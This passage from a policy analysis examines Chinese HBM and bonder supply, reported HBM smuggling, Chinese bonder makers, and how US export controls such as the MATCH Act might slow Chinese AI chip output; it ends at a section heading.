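| CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese firms |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign makers |

Only 16% of the units need HBM stacked in China, so a complete halt to Chinese stacking in 2026 would have cut Huawei's accelerator output by at most about a sixth. A loss of packaging bonders could have affected half of the units, because all those with HBM still need 2.5D packaging.

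The first row is disputed. Huawei calls its own memory HBM but has not said who makes it, and Tom's Hardware lists the 950PR with 112 GB of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the type used in phones. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor dies for HBM, and the 950PR has half the bandwidth of the older 910C. This evidence is fairly persuasive, though Epoch AI allows that CXMT may have designed a hybrid. If the memory is stacked, Chinese firms are bonding far more dies than any of the estimates assume.

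Using slower memory avoids the bonding step but makes a chip less suited to some tasks. The 950PR, for example, is much better suited to reading prompts than to generating text.

The stockpile dates from before the US ban on HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese firms obtained 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Seven million of those arrived in the month between the announcement of the ban and its enforcement. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, allowing for a packaging yield of 80%:

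$$10.4 - \frac{0.3 \times 4 + 0.61 \times 8}{0.8} = 2.8\ \text{million stacks}.$$

At the same yield, these were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. (HBM smuggled in 2025 accounts for the other 150,000 in the table.) Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI expects it to last until some time in 2026. Once it is gone, Huawei will have to get more of its HBM from Chinese factories or smugglers, and Chinese bonders will matter more.

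### The smuggling scheme reported in November 2026

In November 2026, the technology news site The Information described how traders get Samsung and SK hynix memory into China by attaching it to processors that nobody intends to use. According to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*, a man who runs a chip design firm orders HBM for his deliberately weak processors. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join the two, and he ships the packages to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers carry them across the border in luggage and car boots. Workshops in Shenzhen then heat the packages, remove the memory and throw the processors away.

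The method appears to exploit the exemption for HBM already packaged with a processor. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* suggests that the exports may be technically legal, but this seems doubtful because processing is not the main function of these packages.

A broker told The Information that an HBM3E stack now costs about $4,000 in China, up from a few hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the six to eight stacks for one accelerator cost $24,000 to $32,000. Huawei reportedly told some customers that its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would rely heavily on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and that the customers would have to find this memory themselves.

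Most of this is unconfirmed. The account relies on anonymous dealers, and TechRadar notes that it gives no volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* could not verify it and found no agency that had. SK hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The method is plausible because SemiAnalysis described a similar one in April 2025, involving the Samsung distributor CoAsia and the Taiwanese design firm Faraday. Faraday denied breaking export rules, and its president said nobody could recover HBM by desoldering it.

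The quantity is even less certain. Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 accelerators is based on unusual increases in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, which it converts into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the estimate highly speculative. At the street price of $4,000, a 36 GB stack costs $111 per gigabyte. That price includes the margins of several middlemen, but if the distributors also charged much more than $15, the true quantity was smaller. *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026) mentions that smugglers also get memory from old NVIDIA accelerators and surplus stock from cancelled projects.

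The price is useful evidence even if the quantity is unknown, because accelerator makers would not pay $4,000 for a stack unless they had processors and packaging lines ready to use it. The figure comes from one broker, but Reuters' sources also said that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price.

### Packaging and memory shortages elsewhere

Outside China, the step that most limits output has already changed once. In 2023 and 2024, accelerator makers could not get enough CoWoS packaging. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide compiled from other sources, puts TSMC's capacity at roughly 35,000 wafers a month in early 2024, with a target of 110,000 to 130,000 by late 2026. In mid-2025, DIGITIMES forecast only 88,000 for the end of 2026 but still thought a shortage unlikely that year. The capacity forecast was probably too low, because TSMC reports nearly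 doubling its capacity in each of the past three years.

TSMC relieved a severe packaging shortage in about two years because it could buy as many machines as it needed. If governments had frozen its capacity in early 2024, it would have ended 2026 with about 30% of its target. Bonders are only some of the machines in a CoWoS line, but a freeze would have done the most damage while packaging was the step that most limited output.

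By 2026, the shortage had moved to memory. In December 2025, DIGITIMES reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had stationed buyers in South Korea to secure HBM and other memory, and that Samsung's and SK hynix's advanced memory lines were running near full capacity. SK hynix said on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026 that demand was "overwhelming supply". Epoch AI reports that even NVIDIA, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory planned for its next flagship.

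Memory makers are mostly short of DRAM. Wang and colleagues estimate that global DRAM supply will fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low to mid-teens percentage in 2027, which they blame on the years it takes to build a factory. Floor space has been a problem too. In April 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that SK hynix had almost filled its HBM production space and was having trouble adding lines.

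SK hynix also says that customers are accepting shorter stacks so that it can make more of them with the same capacity. This doesn't show whether dies or bonding capacity is short, because cutting a stack from twelve dies to eight gives 50% more stacks from both the same number of dies and the same number of die placements in bonding.

A rough calculation suggests that the three large memory makers have less spare bonding capacity than one might expect. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and use 52% of the world's HBM. Most of those chips carry eight twelve-high stacks, so total HBM output is enough for about 11.3 million such chips. Making that much HBM would take about 350 bonders at 500 placements an hour, or 680 at 260 an hour. The three makers probably own 500 to 800. If HBM output grew by half, they would need about 530 to 1,020.

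### Hanmi's warning

Hsiao writes that the bonder shortage Hanmi has warned of from 2027 would affect AI chip production more widely.

Hanmi benefits when customers order early, and its sales forecast for 2025 proved far too high. In the first nine months of that year, it sold HBM bonders at an annual rate of roughly 120 to 160. If it reached its planned capacity of 420 a year, orders would have to rise about threefold to fill that capacity.

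A large increase is still possible. Wang and colleagues expect Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together to add DRAM capacity of 105,000 wafers a month in 2026, 200,000 in 2027 and 315,000 in 2028. Not all of it will go to HBM, but the part that does will need new bonders, and the memory makers will want them before the wafers arrive. Wang and colleagues don't sell bonders, so their forecast supports the warning better than Hanmi's own word does.

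Even if Hanmi is right, a queue for bonders would not necessarily make bonding the step that limits output. Memory makers could be waiting for machines to equip factories that don't yet have DRAM to stack. Bonding would limit AI chip output only if finished DRAM dies were piling up waiting to be bonded, and there is no public sign of that so far.

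## Can Chinese firms replace foreign bonders?

No Chinese toolmaker has publicly shown that its bonders can stack HBM in volume. Several have delivered hybrid bonders to customers, and at least two report batch or repeat orders, but HBM does not use hybrid bonding yet. There is much less evidence of Chinese TC bonders, which HBM production requires now. But a Chinese memory maker starting with eight-high stacks can use simpler machines than the ones SK hynix is buying.

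### How far each maker has got

A new bonder normally passes through four stages. The maker announces it, ships a machine for trial, wins a customer's approval for a particular process (qualification), and sells enough machines for volume production. Company announcements often leave unclear which stage a bonder has reached. The table gives the furthest stage that each maker's claims support.

| Maker | Machine | Furthest stage | Basis |
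|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Qualified | Customer approval and batch orders, by its own account |
| Naura | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonder | Announced | Its half-year report |
| Piotech | Hybrid bonders of both types | Qualified, for at least one model | Repeat orders |
| Nuohe Jianwei | Hybrid bonder | Probably qualified by one customer | Repeat orders, with other customers still testing |
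| Maxwell | Hybrid bonder | Trial | Delivered to customers for testing |
| Dalian Bio-Chem | Hybrid bonder | Trial | Delivered to customers for testing |
| Qinghe Jingyuan | Hybrid bonder | Announced | Raising money for development and deliveries |
| King Semi | Hybrid bonder | Announced | In development |
| U-Precision | Tools for assembling HBM | Announced | In development |

The best-documented Chinese machine is the Qomola HPD30, a die-to-wafer hybrid bonder that Naura, China's largest chip equipment maker, launched in March 2026. TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026) cites a Chinese report that Naura was among the first firms in the country to have such a machine verified at a customer. By September, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews, the machine had "entered the customer application stage", which could mean almost anything from a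 trial to production. Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026) is more specific, citing Naura's half-year report that the machine had received customer approval and batch orders. Naura has not named the buyer, the number of machines or the product they will make, so the orders may be for only a few machines, and for products such as image sensors rather than AI chips or high-bandwidth memory.

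Piotech mainly makes deposition equipment, which coats wafers with thin films. National Business Daily lists Piotech hybrid and fusion bonders, each in versions for whole wafers and for single dies. Fusion bonding joins only the insulator, without copper pads. The claim of repeat orders comes from a brokerage report cited in *设备龙头北方华创4.05亿收购诺合键维，先进封装布局提速* (张, 2026), which also places the Maxwell and Dalian Bio-Chem machines at the testing stage.

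The best lead on Chinese TC bonders is Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, which cites a Korean report that Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision are developing tools to assemble HBM stacks. The tools are presumably TC bonders or something similar, since CXMT's first HBM will have microbumps. No customer appears to have confirmed using one.

The silence may have a commercial explanation, since a Chinese newcomer would have to compete at home with Hanmi, the world's leading supplier. Hanmi was an official sponsor of the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2026 and presented two 2.5D TC bonders and its Wide TC Bonder there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). Alternatively, Chinese firms may already make TC bonders for memory but prefer not to advertise them, since publicity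 could attract sanctions.

### Accuracy and speed

Among foreign makers, Besi rates its hybrid bonders at nearly 2,000 dies an hour and is aiming for an accuracy of 50 nm. The Investor, a Korean business site, reports an accuracy of 100 nm for Hanwha Semitech's second-generation hybrid bonder.

The Chinese claims are too vague to compare. Nuohe Jianwei reports "nanometre-level" alignment, which could describe an error of 50 nm or 900 nm. If the pads are 3 µm wide, half of TSMC's current pitch, a 50 nm error would hardly matter, but a 900 nm error would shift each pad by almost a third of its width. Speed figures are also missing, and a bonder can usually align each die more accurately if it has more time.

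Good figures alone would not show that Chinese bonders can replace foreign ones. Yu Fenghui, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal, told Securities Daily that competition is moving from accuracy towards the ability to run a whole process in volume, including cleaning and plasma treatment before bonding. He advised Chinese firms to stop focusing on single specifications and to work closely with large HBM and processor customers, using production data to show that their machines are reliable.

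### The deals of October 2026

In October 2026, two of China's largest toolmakers paid to enter hybrid bonding. *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) links their interest to US export controls. Chinese chipmakers can't get the tools to shrink transistors much further, so connecting chips more densely is one of the few ways left for them to improve performance.

Naura agreed on 15 October to buy all of Nuohe Jianwei for 405 million yuan ($60.5 million). Nuohe Jianwei was founded only in April 2025, but it started with a hybrid bonding business it had bought, which included machines, patents or similar rights, and a research team. It lost 29.9 million yuan in 2025 and another 9.4 million in the first half of 2026. Naura says the product is still being developed, tested and introduced to the market, so the repeat orders are probably small.

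Naura already has a qualified bonder of its own, so its most likely reason for buying a loss-making bonder start-up is that the start-up has better technology in some areas. Securities Daily mentions optical alignment, software that corrects positioning errors, and motion control. These are among the hardest parts of a bonder, and Naura would have learned little about them from its work on etching and deposition.

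AMEC, a leading maker of etching tools, announced a much smaller deal on 13 October. It will invest up to 35 million yuan (about $5 million) in Qinghe Jingyuan, partly to develop and deliver hybrid bonders. That is roughly the price of one or two foreign hybrid bonders and 0.3% of AMEC's 2025 revenue. AMEC's own packaging products etch TSVs, cut wafers into dies and deposit metal, so the investment is a cheap way for it to learn about bonding.

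More deals are likely. ETNews reports that AMEC told investors it wants to cover over 70% of the types of equipment needed for advanced packaging within five years, through its own research and acquisitions. The 60% target in China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) is for all high-end chip equipment, not just packaging. The state is also investing. Li, in *China's Big Fund Phase III opens with Piotech Jianke investment*, reports that the third phase of China's national chip fund made its first investment in Piotech's bonding subsidiary, which was seeking money at a valuation of 2.5 billion yuan ($350 million).

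These are large sums for such a small market. The research firm Yole expects world sales of hybrid bonders to reach $397 million in 2030, with growth of 21.1% a year. Working backwards gives

$$\frac{\$397\ \text{million}}{1.211^{5}} \approx \$152\ \text{million}$$

for 2025, which agrees with Saroha's estimate. The valuation of Piotech's subsidiary was therefore more than twice the world's annual sales of hybrid bonders. Besi has about 70% of those sales, according to both Yu and the brokerage report. Investors must expect either much faster growth or a protected Chinese market, and the second would give Chinese makers time to improve even if their first machines were poor.

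### What YMTC's flash memory proves

YMTC provides the strongest evidence that a Chinese firm can do hybrid bonding in volume. Since about 2019, it has sold flash memory made by a method it calls Xtacking. It builds the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the wafers face to face. This lets it use the process best suited to each wafer.

YMTC's success is weaker evidence about Chinese bonders. The company does not publish a list of the bonders it uses. It began production when EV Group and Tokyo Electron could sell to it freely and no Chinese wafer-to-wafer bonder had a track record in volume production, so its first bonders were most likely Austrian or Japanese. Its third factory in Wuhan has reportedly passed 50% domestic equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking tools*, but that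 share could consist entirely of etching, cleaning and other non-bonding tools.

YMTC's method also wouldn't work for CXMT's current HBM, because whole-wafer bonding can't leave out faulty dies. This matters less for flash, because a basic flash chip made this way has two layers, one of them a fairly simple control circuit, and flash memory can tolerate many faulty cells. An eight-high HBM stack needs eight good DRAM dies in a column. The table shows how many dies a manufacturer would use for each good stack, assuming perfect bonding, randomly placed faults and a working base die.

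| Share of DRAM dies that work | Wafer-to-wafer stacks that work | Dies used per good stack, wafer-to-wafer | Dies used per good stack, tested dies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.02% | 35,500 | 23 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 476 | 13 |
| 85% | 27% | 29 | 9.4 |
| 95% | 66% | 12 | 8.4 |

At the 35% die yield that Wang and colleagues assume for CXMT, wafer-to-wafer stacking would produce almost nothing. Even at 85%, it would use three times as many dies as stacking only those that passed testing. CXMT therefore needs die-to-wafer bonding, but YMTC's process provides no practice in handling and placing single thin dies. Die-to-wafer bonding also requires cutting the wafer first, which creates particles that wafer-to-wafer bonding largely avoids.

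YMTC's knowledge of polishing, surface treatment and inspection should transfer better. Chinese firms are already introducing tools for the steps around bonding. Hwatsing, which makes polishing equipment, has supplied machines to the HBM line of a major Chinese memory maker and shipped its first thinning machine for advanced memory in the first half of 2026, according to ETNews. Naura has launched a tool for filling TSVs with copper.

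Wafer-to-wafer bonding could also help CXMT make denser DRAM without the most advanced lithography. CXMT would put the memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers, as YMTC does, so each die would have only one bonded layer. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 35* (2026) raises the question of whether CXMT will use this method for DRAM. Even if it does, CXMT would still have to stack the finished dies to make HBM.

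### Getting by with a worse machine

A Chinese memory maker does not need a bonder as good as Hanmi's. Suppose a domestic TC bonder places only 100 dies an hour and each bond succeeds with a probability of 0.98. Using the same 7,000 operating hours a year as before, it would make

$$\frac{100 \times 7000}{8} \times 0.98^{8} \approx 74{,}000$$

good eight-high stacks a year. A foreign machine placing 500 dies an hour with a probability of 0.995 would make about 420,000. To reach 6.6 million stacks a year, the rate implied by Wang and colleagues' forecast for CXMT at the end of 2026, the memory maker would need about 90 of the domestic machines or 16 of the foreign ones.

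Ninety machines is a manageable number, since Hanmi had capacity for 264 a year in 2024 and Naura is a much larger company. The slow speed would require more floor space, staff and money. The lower success rate would be a bigger problem, because it would waste 15% of the stacks instead of 4%, and CXMT's main shortage is of good DRAM dies.

CXMT's choice of process may make foreign bonders easier to replace. Chen and Li report in *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* that CXMT plans to use MR-MUF for HBM3. MR-MUF does the soldering in an oven, so a Chinese toolmaker could build an accurate placement machine for eight-high stacks without the rapid heating and cooling that make TC bonders difficult to build. This wouldn't work as well for twelve-high stacks, whose thinner dies warp more easily.

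Staying with eight-high stacks reduces memory capacity but not bandwidth, because the number of data lines does not depend on a stack's height. With eight-high stacks of the same dies, Rubin would have 192 GB of memory instead of 288 GB. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would then leave room for about 40 short conversations instead of 110. That is a real loss for a company serving many users, but it can compensate by buying more accelerators or storing the weights in fewer bits. NVIDIA itself is reportedly considering eight-high stacks.

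### Bonding memory directly to older processors

A more ambitious way around the shortage is to stack DRAM on top of the processor with hybrid bonds. Tom's Hardware reports in its overview of hybrid bonding that Chinese researchers have claimed a processor made with 14 nm technology, which is about a decade old, could rival much newer GPUs if combined with domestic DRAM in this way. No Chinese factory has shown that it can make such a product in volume.

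The bandwidth claim is plausible. An 800 mm² processor has room for nearly 10 million contacts at a 9 µm pitch. If one in fifty carried data at just 1 gigabit per second, the total would be about 25 terabytes per second, more than Rubin gets from eight HBM4 stacks.

The problem with this design is its limited capacity. If a DRAM layer stored as much per square millimetre as the 3 GB dies in an HBM4 stack, one layer covering the processor would hold about 17 GB. The 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would have to be spread over nine such chips, before counting the memory needed for conversations. More layers would help, but each one adds bonding errors and makes the processor underneath harder to cool. Older transistors also use more energy for each operation. The design could suit small models or parts of a calculation that need very fast memory, but it isn't a general replacement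 for HBM.

Huawei has a broader proposal, which it calls the Tau scaling law. Hsiao describes it as a way to improve performance by stacking chips and connecting them more densely instead of shrinking transistors. The name presumably refers to τ, the usual symbol for the time a signal takes to charge a wire. Both the resistance and the capacitance of a plain wire grow with its length $L$, so

$$\tau = RC \propto L^{2}.$$

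Halving a wire's length cuts this delay to a quarter, though the gain in a real chip is smaller because designers already break long wires into shorter sections with amplifiers. Stacking two dies can replace a connection several millimetres long with one of a few micrometres.

This is sound physics, but calling it a scaling law overstates the benefit. With each generation, shrinking transistors gave the industry more of them per wafer and reduced the energy each one used. Stacking does neither. A two-layer processor uses two dies, and the heat from both has to leave through much the same surface. Stacking may still suit Huawei, because SMIC can probably make far more processor dies than China has memory for. Huawei loses little by using two dies where a foreign firm would use one if the second would otherwise have had no memory.

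Huawei would still need memory if it stacked its processors, and it would depend more on hybrid bonders. Stacking could also help Chinese toolmakers, because a processor with one bonded layer is a much easier first product than a twenty-high memory stack, and Huawei might need the machines years before HBM makers do.

### Fast or slow replacement

One reason to expect fast replacement is Naura's money and scale. It was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to ECNS's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (2026). The ranking partly relies on estimates, and the revenue forecasts of 46.8 to 52 billion yuan quoted with it look too high. Tom's Hardware reports revenue of 27.1 billion yuan for the first nine months, which suggests about 36 billion for the year, still more than ten times Hanmi's sales. Naura also makes much of the equipment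 used before bonding, so it could develop a complete line.

Chinese memory makers have experienced staff too. Wang and colleagues write that CXMT has recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and that Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Engineers who have run an HBM line know which bonder settings work and which faults to look for. A toolmaker can't learn this by taking a foreign machine apart.

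But new machines take a long time to make reliable. Tom's Hardware reports that qualifying an etching or deposition tool on an advanced production line normally takes 18 to 24 months. Gerald Yin, who runs AMEC, said that even new systems from the largest foreign vendors need two to three years of tuning at leading factories. Bonders could take less time because they affect fewer later steps, but firms with much more bonding experience than Chinese ones have been slow. Hanwha delivered its first hybrid bonder in January 2022, and its second-generation machine was still a step towards production equipment, according to The Investor. In July 2025, Hanmi, the leader in TC bonders, planned to launch its hybrid bonder at the end of 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Invests 100 Billion KRW in Hybrid Bonder Development*.

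Chinese toolmakers also have to improve their machines on a production line that doesn't work well yet. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM Roadblock* reports that CXMT's HBM3 has slipped to the second half of 2026. When most DRAM dies fail and the process keeps changing, engineers can't easily tell whether the bonder caused a bad stack. A memory maker in that position has good reason to use a foreign machine that it knows works, so Chinese factories' preference for foreign tools, which Yin complained was habit, looks sensible for HBM.

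The case for fast replacement seems stronger for basic TC or placement machines. A Chinese bonder good enough for eight-high stacks could plausibly enter production in 2027 or 2028, especially if the buyer accepts low speed. For twelve-high stacks, 2028 to 2030 seems more likely. Chinese hybrid bonders may reach volume production for processors or image sensors before then, but their use in HBM before 2030 would be surprising, since even Samsung and SK hynix may not use hybrid bonding at scale by then. These dates are judgments, and the one for basic machines could be too early or too late because so little is public about Chinese TC bonders.

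CXMT's equipment orders for its new packaging factory in Shanghai are the best test of whether Chinese bonders can replace foreign ones. If the company places a repeat order for dozens of Chinese bonders to stack HBM while it can still buy from Hanmi, the machines must be good enough for volume production. A first order would be much weaker evidence, because CXMT might place it to please the government or to run a trial. Continued purchases of foreign machines would be only weak evidence that replacement will be slow, since a memory maker in a hurry would probably buy them even if a usable Chinese bonder existed.

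## How soon would new controls bite, and how much would they slow AI?

A ban on selling new bonders to China would take roughly one to three years to affect AI training there, and longer if Chinese firms could stock up first. After three years, a ban on new TC bonders would most likely reduce China's HBM output by about a quarter, or by a little under half if suppliers also withheld parts and service. A ban on hybrid bonders would barely affect HBM before 2030. A worldwide freeze on new TC bonders could eventually lead to a far larger loss of computing power, but the machines already installed could still nearly double the world's HBM output.

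All of these estimates are rough, mainly because no Chinese company publishes how many bonders it owns.

### From a rule to a training run

Blocking the sale of a bonder starts to affect AI developers only when accelerators made with that machine would have reached them. The table shows the total time for the steps in between.

| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to legal effect | 1–10 | One month for the HBM ban of December 2024; 240 to 300 days in a bill now before Congress |
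| Order to delivery | 3–6 | Assumption |
| Installation and qualification, familiar model | 2–4 | Assumption |
| Installation and qualification, new type of machine | 18–24 | Tom's Hardware's figure for etching and deposition tools |
| Stacking and packaging | 2–5 | Upper end from Epoch AI, which counts from the DRAM wafer; lower end assumed |
| Start-up in a data centre | 1–3 | Assumption |
| Training a large model | 3–6 | Assumption |

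For a model of bonder the factory already uses, the total is 12 to 34 months. For an unfamiliar type, such as a memory maker's first hybrid bonder, it is 28 to 54 months. A company that only runs existing AI models would feel the loss three to six months sooner, because it can use new accelerators as soon as they work.

New controls reduce tool sales much sooner than they reduce factories' output. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), a former US official's testimony to Congress, cites a finding that American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories within three months of the December 2024 rule. But a factory that stops receiving tools may still have plenty waiting to be installed. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM said Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" their recent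 purchases. Many of those tools were probably still uninstalled. US rules also usually let shipments already on their way arrive, which adds a little more delay.

### The MATCH Act

The most likely new control is the MATCH Act, a bill to make allied countries restrict chipmaking equipment as strictly as the United States does. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

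The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which Washington would impose its own controls on their exports. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), a June version by the bill's sponsor, lengthened the deadline to 240 days and allowed one extension of up to 60 more. If Congress enacted those terms at the end of December 2026, the controls would start in late August 2027, or late October with the full extension.

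Neither text names bonders. The April version lists tools for etching and filling TSVs, and the June version's minimum list covers control entries 3B001 and 3B002 and some lithography machines, while bonders most likely fall under 3B991. But the June version could still reach bonders in two ways:

- Officials can add any machine that no Chinese firm makes in high volume with comparable capabilities. A TC bonder for HBM would seem to qualify today.
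- For certain Chinese factories, the restrictions cover every foreign product containing a chip made with US technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists CXMT among the companies covered, as does Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

The second route would probably close the gap that lets Hanmi ship bonders to CXMT from South Korea without a US licence. South Korea would have to count as an "allied supplier country", meaning one that produces some of the equipment the bill treats as a chokepoint. It would qualify if officials added TC bonders to the list of such equipment, and it may qualify anyway because it has companies that make wafer-processing tools.

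Outsourcing may be a loophole. The April version also covered any factory "manufacturing at the direction of" a listed company, but the June definition drops those words. An independent packaging firm might then be able to buy Korean bonders and stack CXMT's dies, unless officials decided that stacking counts as making an advanced chip. The final text may differ from both versions.

### Buying before the deadline

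Eight months' warning gives Chinese firms time to stockpile, as they have done before. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* found that the average price of lithography systems imported to China rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while ASML's average price for comparable machines rose by about 20%. Chinese buyers had mostly switched to more advanced models. The surge peaked in late 2023, a year after the first broad US controls, and levelled off after Japan and the Netherlands had adopted controls too. So for about a year, the main visible effect of the controls was to increase purchases.

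Bonders would be much easier to stockpile than lithography machines because they cost only $2 million to $3 million each. At its planned capacity of 420 a year, Hanmi could build 280 bonders in eight months. CXMT might need about 240 at the end of 2028 if its DRAM improves. At $2 million each, those 240 would cost $480 million, roughly a fifth of what CXMT is spending on its packaging factory in Shanghai. Hanmi would not sell its whole output to China while SK hynix and Micron were also buying, but even 40 extra machines would make a large difference.

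Before granting the 60-day extension in the June text, the Commerce Department would have to report what it had done to prevent stockpiling. The text doesn't require a similar report for the first 240 days, when most of the buying would happen.

### Four measures compared

The next table assumes each measure takes effect at the start of 2027. Losses are relative to what manufacturers would otherwise have produced. Where a number is followed by a range, the number is the middle case.

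| Measure | Loss measured in | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new TC bonders for China | Chinese HBM | 0% (0–70%) | 23% (0–64%) | 12% (0–40%) |
| No hybrid bonders for China | Chinese HBM | 0% | 0% | 0–10% |
| No hybrid bonders for China | Performance of new Chinese processors | 0% | 0–3% | 0–13% |
| No parts or service for China's TC bonders | Chinese HBM | 0–20% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
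| No new TC bonders, parts or service for China | Chinese HBM | 0% | 44% | 31% |
| No new TC bonders for anyone | World HBM | 0% | 10–36% | 35–63% |

### New TC bonders for China

The first row shows how many bonders CXMT would need and how many it could have. The number needed is based on Wang and colleagues' forecast of 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027, and on assumed figures of 120,000 in 2029 and 150,000 in 2031. The other assumptions are that 45% of DRAM dies work in 2027, 60% in 2029 and 70% in 2031, and that each bonder places 380 dies an hour, midway between 260 and 500.

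The calculation assumes that Chinese toolmakers deliver the equivalent of 50 foreign machines by the end of 2029 and 150 by the end of 2031. The last three columns show the loss of HBM output with different numbers of foreign bonders.

| End of year | Bonders needed | Chinese-made bonders | 20 foreign bonders | 100 foreign bonders | 200 foreign bonders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 67 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
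| 2029 | 195 | 50 | 64% | 23% | 0% |
| 2031 | 284 | 150 | 40% | 12% | 0% |

In the middle case, China owns 60 foreign bonders now and buys 40 more before the deadline. If it owns only 20 and the rule comes without warning, stacking becomes the bottleneck within a year and the loss is severe. If it reaches 200 bonders, the ban has no effect.

Chinese bonders matter almost as much as stockpiling. If none worked in volume production, the middle estimate of the loss would be 49% in 2029 and 65% in 2031. But if CXMT made half as many good DRAM dies as assumed, the 100 foreign machines alone would be enough through 2029.

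A loss of Chinese HBM would reduce Huawei's accelerator output by a smaller percentage, because only some of its accelerators use Chinese HBM. About a sixth did in 2026. If that share reached half by 2029, a 23% loss of Chinese HBM would reduce Huawei's accelerator output by about 12%, not counting any smuggling that offset the loss.

### Hybrid bonders for China

A ban on hybrid bonders would not reduce Chinese HBM output until CXMT adopted them. CXMT will probably do so later than Samsung and SK hynix, which are unlikely to switch at scale before 2029. The 0–10% estimate for 2031 allows for an unexpectedly fast switch.

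The ban could affect processors sooner, because Huawei wants to stack them to compensate for its older transistors. Suppose that by the end of 2029 a tenth of new Chinese accelerators would have had stacked processors, and that stacking would have made each of them 30% faster. Without stacking, the total performance of new chips would be 3% lower. If the share would have reached half by 2031, the loss would be 13%. These are upper estimates, since Naura says a customer has already approved its hybrid bonder, and the ban would leave Naura and its Chinese competitors as the only legal suppliers.

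The main argument for banning hybrid bonders early is that China has few of them and no large factory that depends on them for HBM, so a ban would take effect before China stockpiled them. The estimate of the ban's effect would be too low if Huawei made stacked processors its main product before Chinese hybrid bonders were ready, or if memory makers switched to hybrid bonding early and Chinese HBM with microbumps fell far behind in bandwidth.

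### Parts and service

Most of the debate over servicing is about lithography. McGuire believes China probably couldn't keep its immersion lithography machines running without ASML's help, and ChinaTalk cites experts who expect advanced tools to stop working within a year. But ChinaTalk itself doubts that factories would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ local engineers in China, who could do the same work for another employer. Unauthorised suppliers also sell many replacement parts.

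Bonders need less servicing than lithography machines, so a service ban would probably do less damage. The estimate assumes that poor maintenance cuts each bonder's output by a fifth. A memory maker that could still buy new machines would make up for this by buying 25% more. In 2029 that would mean about 49 extra bonders, costing around $100 million. The loss would be largest at first, before the extra machines arrive.

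The service ban matters much more when combined with a ban on new bonders, because owners can't replace machines that break. If one in ten fails permanently each year, 73 of the 100 foreign bonders in the middle case still work at the end of 2029. At 80% of their normal output, they do the work of 58, and the loss of HBM is 44% instead of 23%. By 2031 the loss is 31% instead of 12%.

The U.S. House of Representatives defined servicing to include installation, training, software updates and advice on the process, and the June text keeps that definition. This matters for bonders because switching them to taller stacks requires so much adjustment. But Eastland reports that negotiators have replaced the ban on servicing with a licence requirement, so the provision's effect would now depend on how often officials deny licences.

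A service ban on lithography could also make restrictions on bonders less useful. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* suggests that losing ASML's maintenance could stall CXMT's plans for advanced memory. If so, CXMT would have fewer DRAM dies to stack and would need fewer bonders, so the combined effect of the two controls would be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

### A limit on new bonders everywhere

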